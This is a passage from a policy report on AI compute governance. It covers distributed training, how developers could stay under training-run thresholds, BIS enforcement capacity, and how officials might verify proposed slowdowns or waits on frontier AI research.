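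At two bytes per parameter, one full exchange of that model would take between 38 and 96 seconds on such a link. A model with 405 billion parameters would take 22 to 54 minutes, so a 29-day run could fit at most 770 to 1,900 exchanges. That could be enough if the sites rarely need to exchange updates. But DeepMind's links were at least 250 times as fast as the one megabyte per second that inspectors might allow under a network limit, so the experiment does not show that developers could train under such a limit.

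Other evidence suggests that training over slow links still reduces model quality. *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026) trained a small model on three supercomputers with different hardware. After 20,000 steps, it had a perplexity of 34.7, compared with 28.2 for a model trained in one place. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next word, so lower is better. Communication added only 6% to the work when the sites exchanged updates least often, but the quality gap was large. The experiment covered one model size and one arrangement of sites, so it is weak evidence of what a frontier developer could achieve. Ansari cites startups that have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents, but also cites a judgment that it is unclear whether such methods can keep up with the frontier.

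The largest companies avoid the problem by building fast links. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes a network of sites that supports a single training job. The Wisconsin and Atlanta data centers are roughly 700 miles apart, according to GeekWire. Epoch AI estimates that the Wisconsin site alone has 446,000 H100-equivalents, enough for a 10^26 run in six and a half days, so Microsoft doesn't need a second site to cross today's thresholds. Companies link sites for ordinary engineering reasons. *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (Shilov, 2026) reports that the biggest clusters are outgrowing what one data center can power and cool.

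The number of owners matters most for oversight. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes runs on several large clusters from runs on computers that many volunteers contribute. Microsoft's sites are visible from space, and one company has the records for all of them. If a developer rented from four unrelated companies, officials would depend on the developer's own report or on the companies comparing records. The November rule counts linked data centers together, but only for customers from embargoed countries.

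Stopping the run is harder too. DeepMind designed its method so that if hardware fails at one site, the others keep training. They would also keep training if one site were ordered to shut down. If a 29-day run used four equal sites and lost one on the first day, it could still finish in about 39 days. An order to the developer would stop all four. Kryś and colleagues add that export controls remain relevant, presumably because a developer needs the same advanced chips wherever it puts them.

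Reinforcement learning is easier to divide, because one data center can generate the model's answers while another updates the model. *TensorHub* (2026) tested this across two data centers. With a basic setup, each chip in the second data center waited 7.8 seconds for a new copy of the model. With the researchers' system, the first two chips waited 2.5 seconds and the others less than half a second, because they could copy from a neighbor. A meter on the second data center would record inference, even though the work was part of training.

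### No large training run at all

Developers already use most of their compute for things other than the training runs that laws cover. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compared OpenAI with two Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they went public.

| Developer | Period | Spending on R&D compute | Share for final training runs |
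|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | Mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | Late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. These figures measure spending. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the computing operations than of the spending. Three companies are also a small sample, and a single video model makes up about 40% of MiniMax's training total. Even so, the pattern holds for companies of very different sizes.

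Inference is also taking a growing share. OpenAI spent about $1.8 billion on it in 2024, roughly a quarter of its compute spending, according to reports that Epoch AI collected. Epoch AI estimated that by 2025 the split between R&D and inference was about even. If OpenAI still gave 10% of its R&D compute to final runs at the end of 2025, those runs used about 87,000 of its 1.74 million H100-equivalents. A government that knew everything about those runs would know what roughly 5% of the company's chips were doing.

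Suppose a developer has a million H100-equivalents and never starts a large run. In 90 days at 40% utilization, it could run 3,100 experiments of 10^24 FLOP each. None would reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP or California's of 10^26. If the developer had already trained a model above 10^26 FLOP and had enough revenue, it would still have to send California regular summaries of the risks from internal use, but if it had never trained a model that large, it would have no obligations.

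Cloud bills would show the size of the operation within weeks, but not its purpose. METR's estimate of how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic depended on access that the company granted.

Full verification would help less here than with a large training run. Sensors can often distinguish training from inference, but an AI agent that designs experiments and a chatbot that answers customers both do inference. Telling them apart requires looking at the prompts and outputs, which is intrusive and takes a lot of compute. The Rundown AI reports OpenAI's estimate that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it covers, with wide variation. Monitoring only the models that a company's own research staff use would take much less compute than monitoring every customer.

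Inference also doesn't have to happen in one place. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance Technical Report* predicts that it will reduce the need for huge data centers and make compute thresholds harder to use. *Beyond Training* (2026) adds that many small deployments could together rival one large one while each stays too small to detect. For such cases, it recommends controlling the chips, which again requires knowing who owns them and where they are.

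### Why ownership is easier to learn than use

In all six situations, it is easier for officials to learn who owns the chips, where they are and who rents them than what they are computing, mainly because buying, building and renting all involve someone else. Nvidia has a record of the sale, a utility has a record of the power connection, and a cloud company has a record of the customer, so officials can ask another party if the owner lies. Usually only the developer knows what a chip is computing, and outside evidence such as power readings supports a probable answer at best.

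A monthly or quarterly report on a data center or a large rental is still useful when it arrives, because data centers stay in one place for years and large rentals usually last for months. Such a report is less useful for tracking how chips are used, because a developer can switch its chips from serving customers to training a model in an afternoon.

The measures therefore complement each other. Only satellite images work without anyone's cooperation, so they are indispensable for monitoring China. Cloud and chip-owner records help in more of the six situations than any other measure. Developers' reports are the only quick source of information on what the compute is for. Location software helps least, although a missing reply might be the first clue to an undeclared site.

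Full verification would add the most where the site is known and the developer has a reason to lie about the work, as in the two cases of domestic training, and the least where the chips are hidden.

### The agency that would have to act

Most of the American measures depend on BIS. In July, the head of the bureau told a House committee that its enforcement resources were "spread too thin" (*FY27 BIS Budget*, Kessler, 2026). The enforcement unit had 299 positions and $122 million for fiscal year 2026, and 25 of its officials worked abroad. That amount would rent 100,000 H100s for 25 days, slightly less time than they would need for a training run of 10^26 operations.

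These people enforce export controls on every kind of product. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025) put the average load at 26 cases and 19 leads per agent. An agent who spent no time on leads would have an average of two weeks a year for each case. Export Compliance Daily (2025) quotes a former senior agent who said that most field offices had only about 10 to 12 agents.

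Kessler asked Congress for $301 million, 669 positions and 65 officials abroad in fiscal year 2027. The number abroad has already grown from the 12 export control officers that Axios (2025) reported in June 2025. But BIS requested $303 million for 2026 and received $235 million, according to Mondaq. Washington Trade & Tariff Letter's *BIS Budget Cuts Draw Further Fire* reports that in March 2025 the White House withheld $20 million that Congress had approved, about a tenth of BIS's budget. GAO, Congress's audit agency, found that BIS had no long-term plan for how many people it needed.

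A full verification regime might need 4,000 inspectors, 160 times as many people as BIS has abroad, so even the full request would be small by comparison.

The Commerce Department (2026) told Congress in February that its fines were too low to deter violations. The maximum is about $374,000 or twice the value of the transaction, according to Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls, Bigger Fines, Tougher Enforcement*. For an illegal sale of 5,000 H100s at $30,000 each, twice the value is $300 million, which should deter any established company. The chance of getting caught is a weaker deterrent, and a shell company that has dissolved won't pay any fine.

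More staff would not help if the department's leaders chose not to act. Former officials allege in CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* that the leaders have already chosen not to act on evidence of smuggling.

The shortage affects some measures much more than others. Finding an undeclared site or a dishonest operator in Malaysia takes investigators, informants and visits abroad. Surveying large US developers takes far fewer people, because there are few developers (BIS estimated at most 15 in 2024) and they would do most of the work themselves.

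## Whether temporary rules help or displace a lasting regime

A new president, a court or an expiry date could end most of the quick measures. A government that also wants a lasting verification regime with China therefore has to ask whether these measures would help bring one about. Supporters think temporary rules would give inspectors the records and experience they need. Critics worry that weak rules will take the place of strong ones.

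### How quick measures could lead to verification

A verification regime would probably start with each country declaring its large clusters. To make an accurate declaration, a government needs an inventory of its chips and data centers, agreed definitions, staff with data center experience, and contacts at the cloud companies. The quick measures could produce all of these, along with evidence of how people evade the rules.

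*Lennart Heim on the compute governance era*, an interview with Rob Wiblin from the time of GPT-4, describes such a path. Developers would start by reporting voluntarily. Governments could later enforce reporting through cloud providers, which are fewer and easier to deal with. Heim wanted a registry of everyone with more than 5,000 chips, and suggested sending chips only to countries that would enforce the same rules. He also wanted to deploy security mechanisms early, using existing ones where possible, because making hardware secure takes years.

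Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, applies similar reasoning to legislation in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He argues that transparency laws such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act came first so that the evidence they produced could shape later laws, and that binding rules are now due.

### How they could displace it

Political attention is limited. *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026) described consensus on federal AI regulation in 2026 as almost unimaginable. A month later, *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reported that Washington was losing patience with AI leaders. If Congress can pass only one AI law in several years, a weak one could use up the opportunity for a stronger one.

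A weak rule also lets companies say that someone is already dealing with the problem. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues along these lines that Amodei's plans would let the industry shape its own regulation, when the Federal Trade Commission could already be much more aggressive in holding it liable for harm. Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) says voluntary company reports have "proven insufficient" and calls for mandatory incident reporting. Both discuss safety oversight in general, so their arguments apply most directly to voluntary compute disclosure and much less to a compulsory survey.

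The other objections are that fixed thresholds go out of date, that a later government can reverse a temporary rule, and that rules aimed at China could make it less willing to accept mutual checks.

### What the record shows

| Measure | What a verification regime could reuse | What withdrawal cost, or would cost |
|---|---|---|
| Biden's survey of developers | Definitions, a list of questions | Reports stopped after less than 15 months |
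| Cloud customer rule | The draft and public comments | No records, because BIS never finished the rule |
| November 2026 rule on rented chips | Records of large Chinese customers at foreign sites | Operators would have less reason to trace customers |
| Reports by the largest chip owners (proposed) | Lists of clusters, recordings of known workloads | Nothing yet |
| Satellite catalogues | Locations and power estimates | Little, since anyone can buy images |
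| Location software | Lists of chips, data on how often honest owners fail the check | New chips might not join the list |
| Developer disclosure | The EU's form for reporting compute | A gap in the record of training runs |

The definitions in compute rules have lasted better than the institutions that used them. California and New York use the same threshold as Biden's order, 10^26 operations, although federal reporting under the order ended before either state passed its law.

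The missing reports are harder to replace. The first building at Abilene started running in September 2025, eight months after the duty to report clusters ended. Epoch AI could reconstruct the site's history from images and company statements, but images taken now can't document a training run that finished a year ago. If reporting resumed in early 2027, officials' records would have a gap of about two years unless they also asked companies for old records.

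Much of what the government collects would be difficult to share with a rival. The Defense Production Act normally keeps survey answers secret, so BIS couldn't simply hand them to Chinese inspectors. BIS could still use the answers to check an American declaration before sending it to China. Satellite images pose less of a problem because each side can buy or take its own.

There is less evidence that quick measures crowd out stronger ones. If Biden's reporting requirement had been holding back better legislation, its removal should have made room for some. Congress has passed no reporting law in the almost two years since. California and New York have passed laws in that time, but neither requires developers to report their compute. This is only weak evidence against the crowd-out argument, because the new administration opposed most AI regulation anyway.

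Voluntary commitments and federal preemption are more worrying. The White House Accord relies on companies to police themselves and doesn't call for compute reports. A federal override of state laws, such as the three-year one in the draft Great American AI Act, could let a weak national standard block stronger state standards. Amodei wants to avoid this by making a federal bill "a floor rather than a ceiling" for safety regulation, as quoted in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Mowshowitz (2026) strongly agrees in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, though he considers Anthropic's own safety standards "woefully inadequate".

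#### Would China still cooperate?

China has reasons to distrust measures that began as export controls. Its regulators have already questioned Nvidia about backdoors, and a location check used to catch smugglers today would look like an American tool even if a treaty later adopted it.

Export controls have not prevented all cooperation. Amodei (2026) notes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the White House has taken steps to set up an incident-reporting hotline with China. A hotline requires much less than inspections, since neither country has to let anyone into its data centers. BIS issued its rule on rented chips after those steps, so it's too early to know how the rule will affect work on the hotline.

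Amodei wants to coordinate with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". These aims could conflict if China demanded easier access to chips in exchange for accepting inspections. Rules that also bind American companies would probably be less of an obstacle to an agreement than export controls. The United States could offer to share its own cluster reports in exchange for China's, but it would give China nothing by sharing a list of the Chinese companies it has refused to supply.

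### Banks, missiles and nuclear fuel

Amodei's September plan called for outside evaluators with employee-like access to AI companies, and he compared them to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors are there only because the government requires them. He thinks voluntary evaluators would be more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before its collapse. Evaluators paid much less than the staff around them might also start looking for jobs at the company.

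In November, Amodei proposed making embedded evaluators a legal requirement, which answers Karpf's first objection. The proposal doesn't settle who would pay the evaluators or how they would stay independent.

Bank reporting offers some support to both sides. Regulators left the US rules that Egan and Heim describe unenforced for 13 years, but the rules eventually became useful without Congress having to start again. However, a compute rule that followed the same path from 2027 would not become useful until 2040.

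Scientific American reports that Anthropic cited agreements on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model for a pause. The 1987 treaty shows that even a full verification regime can be temporary. Its inspections ended in 2001, as planned, and the United States left the treaty in 2019.

Heim suggested a "compute bank", modeled on a nuclear fuel bank, in which an international agency would manage data centers and decide who could use them. The comparison is fairly loose, because the International Atomic Energy Agency's fuel bank in Kazakhstan is a reserve for countries whose normal supply fails, and most reactors never need it. A compute bank would have to supply frontier developers all the time, and companies that already own millions of chips would have little reason to join.

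### The demand for a slower pace

On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. It had 1,134 signatures at launch, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026), and later reached 1,171. The signatories said competition made it hard for any company or country to slow down alone. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown or specify which tools to build.

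The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, added that he would like companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved. According to Mowshowitz in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Dean Ball, another signatory, said he had in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate of progress still much faster than today's. That would be harder to verify than a complete stop, because inspectors can see that chips are switched off but have no agreed way to measure whether research is going at the right speed.

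Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further in September and said companies must slow the pace at which they improve their models. His November essay outlined a law for companies at or near the frontier, which Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, summarizes:

- Companies would assess a model's risks whenever they began training it or using it internally.
- Government or licensed testers could block training as well as releases.
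- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies.
- Companies would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
- Companies could not train or deploy models above certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety and security.

Amodei suggested a wait of 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has adopted only 14 days for itself. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the shorter wait to competitive and investor pressure. During the 14 days, Anthropic's staff may use the new model for safety and security work. The company calls the wait an experiment and may lengthen it.

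#### How much a wait would slow research

The effect depends on how much faster researchers work with the new model than with the old one. If the new model would double their speed, they could do 90 days of work in 45, so a 90-day wait costs them 45 days. In general:

delay = length of wait × (1 − 1 ÷ speedup)

| Speedup from the new model | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
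| 1.3 times | 3 days | 14 days | 21 days |
| 2 times | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 10 times | 13 days | 54 days | 81 days |

The calculation assumes that researchers could use the new model fully from the first day and that a chip shortage would not hold them back. If either assumption is wrong, the delay would be shorter. A wait therefore has little effect when each model is only slightly more useful than the last, and the most effect when AI is rapidly improving itself, which is when Amodei wants it to work.

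That is also when a company would gain most by cheating. Amodei says the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so 81 days could decide which of them is ahead. He puts the US lead over China at no more than six to twelve months. One 81-day delay would use up less than half of a six-month lead, but the delays would add up if every new model triggered one.

### Could quick measures check a 60 to 90 day wait?

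To enforce the wait, officials would have to know when it began, whether the new model was significantly more capable, and whether anyone had used it for forbidden research.

Compute records help a little in determining when a model's training is finished, because a cloud company can often see when a large training run ends. But developers may continue with reinforcement learning for weeks afterward, and a partly trained model may already be good enough to help with research. A law would have to define when training ends and also cover earlier versions of the model.

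Quarterly reports would be too slow. If a developer finished a model on January 2, 2027, a 60-day wait would end on March 3 and a 90-day wait on April 2. Under the schedule BIS proposed in 2024, the next notice after the January one would not be due until April 15. BIS might have known that the run was planned, but it could not rely on the quarterly notices to learn during the wait that training had finished.

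Capability tests, which need access to the model rather than its chips, would have to answer the second question.

The third question is the hardest because, from outside, a model doing forbidden research looks the same as one serving customers. Both are running inference, and cloud bills don't normally show which model ran.

The developer's own records are much more useful. Its software could log which employees and automated agents used the new model, and for what. Embedded evaluators could sample the logs, and keeping them would require no new chips. The evaluators would still face difficult cases because Anthropic's version of the wait exempts safety work. A technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably, for example, may also make it a better researcher. Unless the law covered it, a company could also save the new model's research ideas during the wait and use them on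 the day it ended.

Quick measures could more easily check a ban on starting a large training run. Anthropic has delayed pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It rents most of its chips from Amazon and Google, so those companies could probably confirm that no such run had begun. The check would be harder at Google, which owns its chips, but inspectors could put a meter on the power supply.

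A temporary ban on large training runs is the easiest rule for officials to check, but it may not slow the most important work. During a 90-day ban, a developer could run small experiments, then train the model when the ban ends. With a million H100-equivalents, a 10^26 FLOP run takes only three days, so the ban could delay the developer by less than 90 days.

### Is this regulatory capture?

*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a White House adviser, called Amodei's November plan regulatory capture, which is when companies get the rules written in their own favor. The column is about how the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all asked for strict limits on the same day. In September, Sacks had suggested that a researcher's resignation from Anthropic, which set off the latest push for regulation, was "orchestrated" (Hallas,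 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*). He also argued that AI companies don't need the government's permission to slow down (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*).

Sacks is right that a company can slow down alone, and Anthropic has. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company is also moving more than 100 staff to alignment, security and safeguards work. But Anthropic adopted 14 days while recommending 60 to 90 for everyone, which suggests that competition limits how far it will go, the same problem the employees' letter describes.

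Karpf thinks Amodei's concern is genuine but secondary to his commercial ambitions. He argues that every part of the September plan benefits Anthropic, and that the company would revise any part that got in its way. Requiring everyone to adopt practices that Anthropic already follows would indeed cost its rivals more than it cost Anthropic.

The proposed thresholds make one common form of capture less likely, in which established companies use regulation to keep new ones out. In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed rules only for models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, by companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending. Small startups would be exempt, but the rules could still favor today's leaders over a rival about to cross the thresholds.

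Olson (2026) points out in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* that few people trust the industry or the safety advocates who come from inside it. This is a good argument for collecting evidence from several companies with different interests. Officials should not depend on Anthropic's account of its own wait, or on Nvidia's software as the only record of where Nvidia's chips are.

### Designing a temporary rule that something better can replace

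An expiry date forces lawmakers to reconsider a rule, but it can leave a gap if they miss the deadline, as they have with the Defense Production Act. A reporting duty would be safer if it lasted until a stronger one took effect. An expiry date is more useful on a federal override of state laws. If the override lasted three years and Congress did nothing in that time, the states would get their powers back.

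Thresholds need to change faster than legislatures usually act. Suppose better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given ability every year. An ability that took 10^26 operations when Biden signed his order in October 2023 would take about 1.1 × 10^25 by December 2026, close to the threshold Anthropic now proposes. An agency could lower the threshold quickly if the law allowed it, but a less interested administration could raise it just as quickly. Congress could prevent this by letting the agency lower the threshold on its own but requiring a public comment period before it raised it.

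The Chip Security Act would require a study of stronger mechanisms, which would make regulation less likely to stop at simple location checks. But the study might not be ready until December 2028. In the meantime, the government could get useful evidence by paying for trials of meters, network limits and secure enclosures in working data centers.

Compatible records would also make it easier to move to an international system. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations for training and 3 × 10^25 to generate synthetic data. Under the EU's method the total is 1.1 × 10^26, while in California the developer might count only 8 × 10^25 and stay below the state's threshold. An international body couldn't compare the two totals, but it could use separate figures for each kind of work, along with the type and number of chips, the site and the dates.

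Companies could also store a cryptographic fingerprint of their usage records with a third party each month. The fingerprint would reveal nothing about the records, but inspectors could later use it to confirm that nobody had altered them. Inspectors would still have to compare the records with cloud bills and power readings, because the fingerprint would not prove that the original records were true. A company that started in January 2027 would have a fixed account of that year to show inspectors, even if a treaty took until 2029.
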